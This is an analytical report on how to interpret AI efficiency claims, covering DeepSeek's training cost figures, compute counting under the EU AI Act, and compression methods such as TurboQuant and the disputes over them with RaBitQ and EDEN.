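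| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Benchmark capability of frontier models | 6 | 1–50 | 15 months |
| Ho, for Epoch AI | Judgement covering all training | 10 | 2–50 | 1 year |
| Scher | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 2–200 | 7 to 10 months |

Forecasting when an existing capability will become available below a compute threshold requires a catch-up rate. The evidence supports a rate of about 10- to 20-fold a year, though it could be much higher or lower. At 10- to 16-fold, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP would need only 10^25 after 10 to 12 months. At the older rate of 2.7-fold, this would take more than a year longer. The forecast should start from an efficient leading model, because the first model to reach a capability may have used far more compute than necessary.

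The trend in capability is often enough to forecast what next year's best models will be able to do. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built from benchmarks, the best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. About 0.3 units of that would have come without any growth in compute. A forecast needs to separate out this share only if compute is likely to grow faster or more slowly than before.

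If growth in compute stopped altogether, because of a legal limit or a shortage of chips, past rates of efficiency improvement would probably overstate future gains. Forethought estimated this effect for 2017 to 2025, using an earlier version of the figures from Gundlach and colleagues. Efficiency improved 21,400-fold with compute rising as it did, but would have improved 155-fold with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. The compute needed for a given level of performance would have halved about every 13 months instead of every 7, and most of the smaller gain would still have come from the one-off switch to Transformers. This suggests that a cap on training compute would stay effective for longer than the usual rate of 3-fold a year implies. Forethought adds that progress at a much higher fixed level of compute could look quite different. Ho notes in his essay that capabilities had recently improved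 without much growth in training compute, which he attributes mainly to better data.

Small developers should expect gains closer to those Patel and Han measured at 10^19 FLOP than to the rates at the frontier.

To judge whether a new method is ahead of the trend, a forecaster needs a rate that covers the same kind of improvement. Ho's rate of 10-fold a year also includes later training stages, so it is a poor benchmark for a method that halves only the compute for the main training run. Against that rate, the method would seem to be worth less than four months of progress, instead of about eight at 2.7-fold a year.

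## What the price of a cheap training run leaves out

Forecasters need to know how many operations a training run took, but many efficiency claims are publicised as a sum of money. The most famous is that DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, cost $5.6 million. DeepSeek published this figure as a final-run cost, meaning the cost of the one training run that produced the model. Much later coverage treated it as the price of building such a model from scratch.

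### Where the $5.6 million comes from

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the Nvidia H800 GPU hours used in each stage of training and multiplies them by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour.

| Stage | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
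| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The rent is hypothetical, since DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 chips. The choice of rent matters little compared with what the total excludes. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives April 2026 rents of $2.49 to $2.69 an hour for the similar H100, which would raise the total to between $6.9 million and $7.5 million. Right after giving the total, DeepSeek notes that it covers only the official training of V3 and leaves out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

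This qualification was often omitted. By February 2025, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) had repeated the $5.6 million figure and called it a fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. That ratio is meaningful only if both costs cover the same items. Some journalists were more careful. In heise online's *DeepSeek*, the reporter quoted the exclusions and judged that the sum was probably a small part of the total cost.

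DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. Investors around the world then sold technology shares because they feared that cheap models would threaten Nvidia and other leading AI companies, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. V3's cost table, with its list of exclusions, had been public for about a month.

### Checking the run against the chip's peak speed

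Some sceptics suspected DeepSeek of understating the cost. Anyone can test this with the 6 × N × D formula and the chip's data sheet. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token, so the main run took about

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The share of the chips' peak speed that this implies is

utilisation = 6 × N × D / (3,600 × H × P)

where H is the number of GPU hours and P the peak speed of one chip in operations per second. The 2,664,000 hours come to 9.6 × 10^9 seconds, so each chip averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) give the H800's peak on 16-bit numbers as 9.89 × 10^14. V3's utilisation was therefore about 35 per cent, at the top of the 15 to 35 per cent that they assume for main training runs on this chip.

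DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip has a higher peak speed. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts utilisation at only 23 per cent of an 8-bit peak of 1.5 × 10^15 operations per second. By that measure, the run was surprisingly expensive. The likely reason is that a mixture-of-experts model requires chips to exchange data constantly, and the H800 has slower connections between chips than the H100.

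A more complete operation count gives a similar result. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts the training work at 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion by the simple formula. That raises the total to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP and utilisation to 39 per cent of the 16-bit peak. A claim of only 500,000 GPU hours would have been false, because the chips would have had to run faster than even their 8-bit peak.

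The published model confirms the parameter count, but DeepSeek supplied both the hours and the number of tokens, so a company that understated both in the same proportion would pass this check. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) partly addresses this by using a general rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 13.4 trillion tokens, 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU hours. The rule can't prove how much text DeepSeek used, but it shows that the reported amount is ordinary for a model of this size. The same calculation gives a cost of $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's figure, mainly because it assumes cheaper computing.

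The size of V3's apparent efficiency gain depends on which model it is compared with. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with the largest Llama 3.1 model, which took 30.84 million GPU hours to train, 11 times as many as V3, and performed no better. Most of that difference arises because the Llama model is dense, with 405 billion parameters, and by Zhao and colleagues' count needs 9.8 times as many operations per token. It is also one of the two models that Scher's critic considered inefficient for their time. Epoch AI finds that V3 took about half as much compute as the smaller Llama 3 70B and scored clearly better. Epoch AI considers this normal algorithmic progress and estimated that DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American companies in software efficiency.

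### Experiments, hardware and staff

Companies rarely disclose what they spend on experiments. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to reveal their research computing bills when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared these bills, and an earlier estimate for OpenAI, with the likely cost of the final training runs behind each company's released models.

| Company | Spending on research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
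|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, 2024–2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, 2024–2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. MiniMax's share is the least certain, because about 40 per cent of its final-run total is a rough estimate for one video model. Without its video models, the share falls to about 12 per cent. If V3's final run made up between 9.6 and 22.6 per cent of all the computing behind it, the total would have cost $25 million to $58 million. This range is rough, because the shares cover a year's worth of models and DeepSeek may work differently. The final runs' share of operations is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

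The pattern also appears in academic work. *DeepLoop* (2026), a paper on a new model design, reports about 3,700 GPU hours for its published language-modelling experiments and about 7,000 more for unpublished variants and tests. Counting only the published runs would miss almost two-thirds of the computing.

Whether the total should include experiments depends on its purpose. A team that already knows which ideas worked can skip many of the failed experiments, so the final-run cost gives some indication of how cheaply a well-informed rival could repeat the result. But rivals still have to do a lot of testing. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) spend much more on experiments than on final runs, even though they can learn from the leaders.

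Counting all of a developer's hardware can overstate the cost of a model. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimates that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, its sister investment firm, shared about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, and the same analysts put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion. While $5.6 million understates the cost of V3, $1.6 billion overstates it, because the two firms also used the chips for trading, serving customers and other models over several years. V3's reported hours amount to 57 days on 2,048 chips. Renting that cluster for a year at $2 an hour per chip would cost about $36 million, which is closer to what a research team needs to experiment between official runs.

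The price of a training run also leaves out staff and other running costs. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at $9.7 billion, of which about $4.1 billion went on training models.

### R1's $294,000

In September 2025, *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper that included a cost table for the first time. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the work took 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000 at the same rent of $2 an hour. An experimental version called R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, R1 itself took 41,000, and creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000.

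All of this work started from the finished V3 model. Adding V3's final run brings the total to about $5.87 million, and the R1 stage is 5 per cent of that. DeepSeek had also tested its methods on a model with 30 billion parameters, using older A100 chips, but did not disclose what those tests cost. Some news reports presented the $294,000 as the whole cost. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China's Astonishing DeepSeek* described it as the cost of training the model. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared it with a 2024 forecast that the cost of building new models would soar. But Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* and The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* explained that the figure excluded the base model.

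Before DeepSeek disclosed the cost of the R1 stage, Epoch AI had estimated it at about $1 million, more than three times the disclosed figure. For the plausibility check, dividing Epoch AI's estimate of 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP for R1-Zero by the reported 101,000 chip-hours gives 1.7 × 10^15 operations per second per chip, which is above the 8-bit peak. Either the operation count was too high or DeepSeek understated the hours. The count is more likely to be wrong, because Epoch AI had to guess how many answers the model wrote at each training step. It assumed 65,536 and called this its biggest uncertainty. DeepSeek reports only 512 for a smaller model trained in a similar way. Reinforcement learning is generally harder to check than a main training run, because the chips spend much of their time generating text, with low and variable utilisation.

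### Reasoning models for tens of dollars

Early in 2025, researchers at Stanford, the University of Washington and elsewhere released s1, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the training as 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven GPU hours. At 2026 rental prices, that would cost less than $20.

The researchers began with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a finished model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Even at the chips' peak 16-bit speed, seven GPU hours can provide only about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP. If Alibaba had trained its model on as much text as DeepSeek used for V3, that training would have taken 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 100,000 times as much.

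The worked solutions that s1 learned to imitate also came from a stronger model, Google's Gemini, so s1 is a case of distillation. *s1* (2025) reports collecting 59,000 examples and keeping 1,000. The seven hours cover neither this selection nor the computing Google used to train Gemini.

Part of s1's performance came from extra computing at the time of use. When the model was about to end its reasoning, the software could block the end marker and add the word "Wait", which made the model continue. Accuracy rose with longer reasoning, and users pay for that extra computing with every question.

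Other cheap reasoning models also started from existing ones. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* lists DeepScaleR, at 3,800 GPU hours and about $4,500, among the models built on DeepSeek's. These projects show that adding reasoning ability to a good base model can be very cheap, which matters for judging what small groups can do with published models. They provide very little evidence about the compute needed to create a capable model in the first place.

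Distillation can let a developer benefit from compute that a competitor used to train its models. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's report that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models. DeepSeek also distilled from its own work, using an R1-series model to teach V3 to reason. The 5,000 GPU hours it lists for V3's last training stage don't include training that teacher.

### What European law counts

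The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out which computing counts towards the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. As a general rule, developers should count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. The table compares this rule with the published costs.

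| Item | V3, $5.6 million | R1, $294,000 | s1, under $20 | European count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training of the base model | Included | Left out | Left out | Included |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| Generating synthetic data | Not stated | Included | Left out | Included, unless the data are public |
| Training a separate teacher model | Left out | R1-Zero included | Left out | Left out |
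| Earlier experiments | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out if they only taught people lessons |
| Staff and buying hardware | Left out | Left out | Left out | Not relevant |

Developers have to count the computing used to generate private synthetic data, including text they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computing for all 100 counts. Developers can leave out the computing for safety tests, for training reward models that grade answers during reinforcement learning, and for recomputation to save memory. An 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent.

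The computing used to train a parent model counts towards a new model's total if the developer starts from the parent's parameters, but not if the developer only trains on the parent's outputs. DeepSeek, for example, used R1's 800,000 fine-tuning examples to train smaller models as well. A model of V3's design would need about 10^21 FLOP to write them, at the 8,000 tokens per example that Epoch AI assumes. Generating this private data would add that amount to a smaller model's count, but the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP spent on V3's main training would be left out. The total for a distilled model can therefore greatly understate the computing behind its abilities. The Commission can still designate such a model on other grounds. New York's amended law has the same gap in what it counts.

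A different rule applies when one company modifies another's model. As an indicative criterion, the European Commission treats the modifying company as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the company can't find out or estimate the original amount, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

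The Commission's approach would treat R1 as a later stage of V3 and add the two amounts of compute, because DeepSeek built R1 from its own model. An outside company doing the same work would have used only about 5 per cent as many GPU hours as V3's training, far below the threshold of a third. Yet the work raised the score on a difficult mathematics competition from 39.2 to 79.8 per cent, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. The Commission chose its criterion because it expects large modifications to change a model significantly, but small ones can too, as with R1. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third and that its approach may change.

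### The operation counts of DeepSeek's 2026 models

An outsider can't tell from the published numbers which side of the European threshold V4-Pro, the larger version of DeepSeek's next generation, is on. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the model has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The simple formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3 per cent below the threshold. For V3, the more complete count was 13 per cent higher than the formula's result, and a similar correction would put V4-Pro above the threshold. That correction may not apply to V4, which has a different attention design, but the later training stages would add to the total.

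At V3's computing speed and GPU rental price, V4-Pro's main run would have taken about 7.9 million GPU hours and cost $16 million. Both figures would probably have been higher even on the same chips, because this estimate counts each token only once and DeepSeek had to return to earlier saved states after sudden jumps in V4's loss. It reported no such setbacks for V3.

The main training run for V4-Flash, the smaller version, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, only 24 per cent less than V3's. V4-Flash has 65 per cent fewer active parameters than V3 (13 billion against 37 billion), but DeepSeek trained it on more than twice as many tokens (32 trillion). DeepSeek reports that before fine-tuning, V4-Flash beat V3.2, an improved version of V3, on most benchmarks. That is a real gain in efficiency, though some of it comes from better data.

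To finish V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming, then used them to train a single model through distillation. Under the European rule on distillation, the compute used to train the specialists appears not to count towards V4's total.

### The price charged and the cost incurred

Many recent claims concern the price of using a model, which is even less directly related to training compute than the price of a training run. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (August 2026) reported a research firm's finding that V4-Flash was more than 100 times cheaper to run on benchmark tests than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a later version, V4.1 Flash, also needs much less memory.

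A price includes the seller's margin. When R1 appeared, DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million tokens of output, and OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable model o1, 27 times as much. Epoch AI attributed most of the gap to OpenAI's higher margin. For example, if OpenAI's margin had been 80 per cent of its price and DeepSeek's had been zero, o1 would have cost about five times as much to run as R1. A company may also sell below cost to win customers, in which case its low price is weak evidence that its model is efficient.

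Downing (2026), in *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim*, describes a company that tried to get the claimed savings by running a DeepSeek model itself. Renting four chips cost $13,200 a month, twice its bill for Claude, and the company couldn't match DeepSeek's own list price. A provider can share its chips among many customers, while a single company pays for them even when they are idle. So the same model, with the same training compute, can be much cheaper than a rival or twice as expensive, depending on who runs it and how busy the chips are.

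## What a compression ratio saves in practice

Providers can make a model cheaper to run by compressing it, and they usually announce the result as a ratio, such as four times smaller or six times less memory. The nominal ratio compares the number of bits or weights before and after compression. The measured saving in memory, time or money is usually smaller, because part of the system stays uncompressed and decoding the compressed part takes extra data and computation.

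### Quantization and its overhead

Quantization replaces each number with a short code. In a simple 4-bit scheme, the software takes a small block of weights and divides the range from zero to the largest absolute value into equal steps. Suppose a block contains 0.42, −0.17, 0.09 and −0.70. With codes from −7 to 7, one step is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1, so the software stores the codes 4, −2, 1 and −7 along with the step size. When the model runs, the software multiplies each code by the step size to get 0.4, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.7.

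The step size takes up memory too. If each block of 32 4-bit weights shares a 16-bit step size, each weight takes 4.5 bits in total, so the block is 3.6 times smaller than at 16 bits instead of 4 times. *TurboQuant* (Zandieh and Mirrokni, 2026) puts this kind of overhead at one or two bits per number for many methods, which would turn a nominal 3-bit format into a 4- or 5-bit one.

The compression ratio also depends on the original number format. Compressing to 4 bits gives a ratio of 8 from 32-bit numbers, 4 from 16-bit and 2 from 8-bit. Language models normally run on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so few providers could save a factor of 8 this way.

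### Pruning

To prune a network, a developer typically ranks the weights by size, sets the smallest to zero, retrains the rest to recover accuracy, and repeats. Removing 90 per cent of the weights gives a nominal compression ratio of 10. But the compressed file also has to record where the remaining weights belong. If it uses one bit per original position and 16 bits per remaining weight, the average is 0.1 × 16 + 1 = 2.6 bits per original weight, a real ratio of about 6. The model may not run any faster, because ordinary matrix hardware takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. Removing whole layers or blocks saves time, but usually reduces accuracy more for the same number of weights removed.

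In *What Is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020), Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues reviewed 81 papers and could not establish which methods were best or how far the field had come in three decades. The papers used 49 datasets and 132 network designs, in combinations that rarely overlapped. More than a quarter did not compare their method with any earlier pruning method. Reported operation counts for the same unpruned network differed by up to a factor of four.

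Nvidia's data-centre chips can now skip half the multiplications if two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, which at best doubles the speed of that step. It has also become easier for outsiders to repeat a comparison, as several did with TurboQuant, because compression researchers tend to test on the same few public language models and release their code.

### Why the KV cache matters

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each new token it looks back at all the earlier ones. In every layer, it compares a list of numbers for the new token, the query, with a stored list for each earlier token, the key. The comparison gives an attention score, which determines how much of another stored list, the value, the model uses. Keeping the keys and values in memory avoids recalculating them at every step. This store is the KV cache, and in a standard model its size is

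bytes per token = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

where the 2 covers keys and values, and heads are parallel sets of keys and values within a layer. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, has 32 layers with 8 such heads of 128 numbers each, so at 16 bits the cache takes 131,072 bytes per token. Its weights take about 16 gigabytes (GB). The table shows what a sixfold compression of the cache does to the total.

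| Text in the cache | Cache at 16 bits | Cache, six times smaller | Reduction in total memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.13 GB | 0.02 GB | 1.01 times |
| 100,000 tokens | 13.1 GB | 2.2 GB | 1.6 times |
| Ten users with 100,000 tokens each | 131 GB | 22 GB | 3.9 times |

Compressing the cache helps a provider with many users and long texts a lot, but it barely helps someone asking short questions on a laptop.

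### How TurboQuant works

TurboQuant is a method for compressing the KV cache and similar collections of vectors (lists of numbers). Zandieh and Mirrokni, both at Google, announced it in a blog post on 24 March 2026, but the paper, *TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025), had been public since April 2025.

The method deals with a weakness of simple quantization. If the block in the earlier example also contained a weight of 7.0, one step would grow to 1.0, and three of the other four weights would round to zero. TurboQuant avoids such outliers in these steps:

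1. The software stores the vector's length, scales the vector to length 1 and multiplies it by a fixed random rotation. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the model can still calculate attention scores, but it spreads an outlier over all the coordinates.
2. In a rotated vector of d numbers, each number follows almost exactly a bell curve with variance 1/d, whatever the original data looked like. The best rounding levels can therefore be worked out in advance. At 2 bits they are ±0.453/√d and ±1.51/√d, and no block needs its own step size.
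3. Rounding makes the attention scores slightly wrong on average. One version of TurboQuant spends one bit per number on correcting this. It multiplies the rounding error by a random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results.

For a vector of length 1 and b bits per number, Zandieh and colleagues prove that the average squared error is at most about 2.7 / 4^b. They also prove that no method can guarantee less than 1 / 4^b for every vector. *Block-Sphere Vector Quantization* (Ann, Lee and Oh, 2026) later corrected and sharpened this lower bound. The two original bounds differ by a factor of about 2.7, and each extra bit divides the error by four, so even a perfect method of this kind could save only about 0.7 more bits per number at the same error. Better rounding alone will not bring another sixfold reduction, though methods that exploit patterns in the data or store fewer vectors can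 save more.

### Six times less memory

Zandieh and Mirrokni claim that TurboQuant reduces cache memory by a factor of at least six with perfect results on a retrieval test, and that it can compress the cache to 3 bits per number without loss of accuracy. Those two figures don't match if the original cache uses 16 bits per number, because going from 16 bits to 3 reduces memory by a factor of only about 5.3.

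Zandieh and colleagues make smaller claims in the paper. They report compression of 4 times on the retrieval test, and elsewhere of at least 4.5 times or more than 5 times. They found no loss of quality at 3.5 bits, which is 4.6 times smaller than 16 bits. A sixfold saving requires the 2.5-bit setting, which is 6.4 times smaller and caused a marginal loss.

The 2.5-bit figure also shows how easily overhead can be left out of a calculation. The paper describes storing 32 of every 128 numbers at 3 bits and the other 96 at 2 bits, and gives the average as 2.5, but the correct average is 2.25. Gao, Gou and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting RaBitQ and TurboQuant*, get 2.5 by including two 16-bit scaling values for each vector.

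Investors reacted to the larger number. The Next Web's *Google's new compression algorithm cut memory stocks within hours of publication* (2026) reported falls of 3 per cent for Micron, 4.7 per cent for Western Digital and 5.7 per cent for SanDisk. *A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work* (Ben-Basat, Ben-Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) cites press reports that Samsung Electronics fell 4.8 per cent and SK Hynix 5.9 per cent in South Korea. The method had already been public for eleven months. Analysts quoted by The Next Web warned that compression algorithms had existed for years without much effect on how much memory companies bought. Memory is also only part of a data centre's cost, and providers may use the freed memory to process longer texts or serve more users.

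### Eight times faster

The other headline figure was a speed-up of up to eight times on an Nvidia H100 processor. It covers only one step, the calculation of attention scores, and compares 4-bit keys with 32-bit ones. The speed-up equals the ratio of bits, which is plausible because the chip spends most of this step reading keys from memory. But the cache usually stores 16-bit numbers. If the time depends only on how much the chip reads, 4-bit keys would be at most four times as fast as 16-bit keys and twice as fast as 8-bit ones.

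Amdahl's law, which also limited the supercomputer kernels of the 1990s, then gives the effect on the whole program. If the step takes 30 per cent of the running time and becomes eight times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / (0.7 + 0.3 / 8) ≈ 1.36

| Format of the original keys | Largest speed-up of the step | Speed-up of the whole, if the step takes 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 8 | 1.36 |
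| 16-bit | 4 | 1.29 |
| 8-bit | 2 | 1.18 |

If the step takes 30 per cent of the total time, eliminating it would make the whole process only 1.43 times as fast. The 30 per cent is illustrative, and the real share rises with the length of the text. VentureBeat nevertheless ran a headline about an algorithm that speeds up AI memory eightfold and cuts costs by 50 per cent.

### What a serving system measured

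The best independent measurements come from *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, by Kurtić, Goin and Marques of Red Hat AI. They tested the version of TurboQuant built into vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, and FP8, an 8-bit cache format that recent Nvidia chips can calculate with directly. In the table, capacity is the amount of text that fits in the same memory and throughput is the number of tokens processed per second, both relative to a 16-bit cache.

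| Cache format | Nominal ratio | Measured capacity | Throughput, Qwen3 30B | Throughput, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 2 | 2 | About 100% | About 100% |
| TurboQuant, 8-bit keys and 4-bit values | 2.7 | 2.4 | 80% | 75% |
| TurboQuant, 4-bit | 4 | Up to 3.4 | 73–80% | 75% |
| TurboQuant, 3-bit | 5.3 | Up to 3.7 | 73% | 66% |

vLLM leaves the first and last layers uncompressed, which explains part of the gap between nominal and measured capacity. If four of a model's 80 layers stay at 16 bits and the rest are compressed to 4, the average is 4.6 bits and the compression ratio drops from 4 to 3.5, before any other overhead.

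TurboQuant made the models slower because vLLM has to convert the compressed numbers back to 16 bits before calculating with them. *Some Thoughts on the TurboQuant Buzz on Social Media* (2026) had warned of such delays in March. Google measured its eightfold speed-up with different software, and better code could narrow the gap in vLLM. At 75 per cent of the throughput and the same hourly rent for chips, each token costs a third more.

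The extra capacity does help when memory runs out. Kurtić and colleagues sent a burst of requests to Llama 3.3 70B on four H100s. With a 16-bit cache, the slowest 1 per cent of users waited at least about 17 seconds for the first token, because new requests had to queue for memory. With TurboQuant, this figure stayed below 3.5 seconds. FP8 reduced it to about 1.3 seconds and also generated later tokens faster. AMD, which makes rival chips, reports benefits from a modified version of TurboQuant in a similar situation. More of the earlier text fitted in the cache, so the system could reuse it instead of processing it again, and the typical wait for a first token fell below one second.

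For most uses, the sensible baseline for TurboQuant is FP8, which halves the cache with almost no loss of speed or accuracy. Compared with FP8, the 4-bit version of TurboQuant holds about 1.7 times as much text, but it runs at about three-quarters of the speed and loses some accuracy.

### The comparison with RaBitQ

Zandieh and colleagues also compared TurboQuant with RaBitQ, a 2024 method from Nanyang Technological University. They timed each method compressing 100,000 vectors to 4 bits per number. For vectors of 1,536 numbers, they reported 2,268 seconds for RaBitQ and 0.0013 seconds for TurboQuant, a ratio of about 1.7 million.

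Jianyang Gao, RaBitQ's first author, objected publicly in March 2026. *TurboQuant and RaBitQ*, Gao's statement on DEV Community, quotes a May 2025 email from Majid Daliri, TurboQuant's second author, explaining that the RaBitQ test had used a single processor core with multiprocessing disabled. TurboQuant had run on an Nvidia A100 GPU. Daliri had also tested his own Python translation of RaBitQ, although the original, faster C++ code was public.

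The paper did disclose that RaBitQ ran on an ordinary processor, and said this was because it had no version suited to GPUs. The GPU version that Gao and colleagues cite dates from 2026, so this may have been accurate at the time. But readers could not have known about the single core or the translated code, the kind of details Bailey's guidelines required authors to disclose. Gao calls the unfair set-up deliberate. The emails show that at least one TurboQuant author knew of the problem months before the paper went to a conference, but they do not show why the team chose that set-up.

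When Gao and colleagues ran both methods on the same kind of GPU, RaBitQ was 1.2 to 1.8 times as fast as TurboQuant. They have an obvious interest in the result, but they published their code. They also found that TurboQuant took up to about 100 times as long as the TurboQuant paper reported.

A rough calculation supports their doubts about the reported times. Rotating a vector of d numbers with an ordinary matrix takes about 2d² operations, so rotating 100,000 vectors of 3,072 numbers takes about 1.9 × 10^12. Zandieh and colleagues reported 0.0021 seconds for this case, which implies about 900 trillion operations per second, almost three times the A100's rated speed on 16-bit numbers. Either the timed program used a special rotation that needs far fewer operations, or the timing left out part of the work.

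Gao also complained that the TurboQuant paper called RaBitQ's theoretical guarantees "suboptimal" without evidence, when the RaBitQ paper had proved that they match the best possible growth rate. TurboQuant's own proof limits the average squared error but gives weaker protection against rare large errors. Gao's other complaint was that the TurboQuant paper didn't acknowledge that both methods begin with a random rotation.

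The main source for Google's side of the dispute is the reply that Gao quotes. Amir Zandieh, TurboQuant's first author, promised to correct the statements about theory and experiments, but only after the conference at which the paper was to appear. He declined to discuss the similarity to RaBitQ in the paper, because random rotation "has become a standard technique in the field". He is right that the idea was not unique to RaBitQ, so the paper need not credit RaBitQ with inventing it. But a paper that tests its method against RaBitQ should still explain what the two have in common.

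The dispute matters less for the KV cache than the timings suggest. RaBitQ and TurboQuant save the same amount of memory at the same number of bits. Gao and colleagues found RaBitQ clearly more accurate at 2.5 bits, but the two about equally accurate at 3.5 bits, the setting at which TurboQuant claims no loss.

### EDEN and the age of the idea

Ben-Basat and colleagues, who include the developers of DRIVE (2021) and EDEN (2022), show that the basic version of TurboQuant is a special case of the older EDEN method. Both methods rotate the vector, then round each number using the same set of levels. EDEN also multiplies the result by a scale chosen to reduce the error, whereas TurboQuant in effect fixes that scale at 1. EDEN's developers designed it for a different purpose, sending model updates between computers that train together.

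Ben-Basat and colleagues repeated all of TurboQuant's accuracy experiments with its published code and added EDEN, which was more accurate in every one. In the basic version the difference is small, with EDEN's squared error lower by between 0.13 per cent at 1 bit and 2.25 per cent at 4 bits for vectors of 128 numbers. The difference is large in the version with the correcting bit, where 2-bit EDEN is more accurate than 3-bit TurboQuant. They did not compare running times.

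Ann and colleagues, at Seoul National University, reach similar conclusions by calculation and also propose a method, BlockQuant. The table gives errors for vectors of length 1 with many dimensions. The last two columns are for the versions that estimate attention scores without bias.

| Method | Squared error at 3 bits | Score error at 2 bits, times d | Score error at 3 bits, times d |
|---|---|---|---|
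| TurboQuant | 0.0345 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| EDEN | 0.0345 | 0.133 | 0.036 |
| RaBitQ | 0.0374 | 0.135 | 0.039 |
| BlockQuant | 0.0271 | 0.113 | 0.028 |

No older method is best on every measure, since Ann and colleagues find that RaBitQ protects best against rare large errors. TurboQuant's correcting bit looks like a poor use of memory, and Gao and colleagues left it out of their cache tests because users had found that it could harm attention.

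EDEN has offered nearly the same compression since 2022, so a forecaster dating the gain should treat TurboQuant more as a known technique applied to a new use than as a sudden sixfold advance in March 2026.

### A real advance with two ratios

An accurate compression claim can give very different impressions depending on the baseline. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes a model whose main KV cache takes 890 bytes per token. In a single sentence, DeepSeek describes this cache as about 437 times smaller than that of its first model, DeepSeek-V1, and about 4 times smaller than that of V4-Flash, the new model's immediate predecessor.

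Both ratios are correct. The larger version of DeepSeek's first model had 95 layers, with 8 heads of 128 numbers each, stored at 16 bits. The formula for cache size gives 389,120 bytes per token, or 437 times 890 bytes. The fourfold ratio implies about 3,600 bytes per token for V4-Flash.

| Model | Main cache per token | Main cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V1 | 389,120 bytes | 389 GB |
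| V4-Flash | About 3,600 bytes | About 3.6 GB |
| V4.1-Flash | 890 bytes | 0.89 GB |

The larger ratio, 437, covers almost three years of work, including several intermediate models with smaller caches than the first. It is also hypothetical, because the first model could read only about 4,000 tokens at a time and so never needed more than 1.6 GB of cache. A provider that replaced V4-Flash would cut its cache by a factor of 4. A forecaster who treated 437 as the gain from the latest release would overstate that gain about a hundredfold.

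The fourfold gain comes from two changes. DeepSeek stores most of the cache in 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, with an 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers. The scale brings the average to 4.5 bits per number, so this part of the cache shrinks by a factor of 1.8 rather than 2. The remaining factor of a little over 2 comes mainly from letting several layers share one set of keys and values. Better rounding can't produce this second saving, and the sharing had to be built into the model before training, whereas TurboQuant works on finished models.

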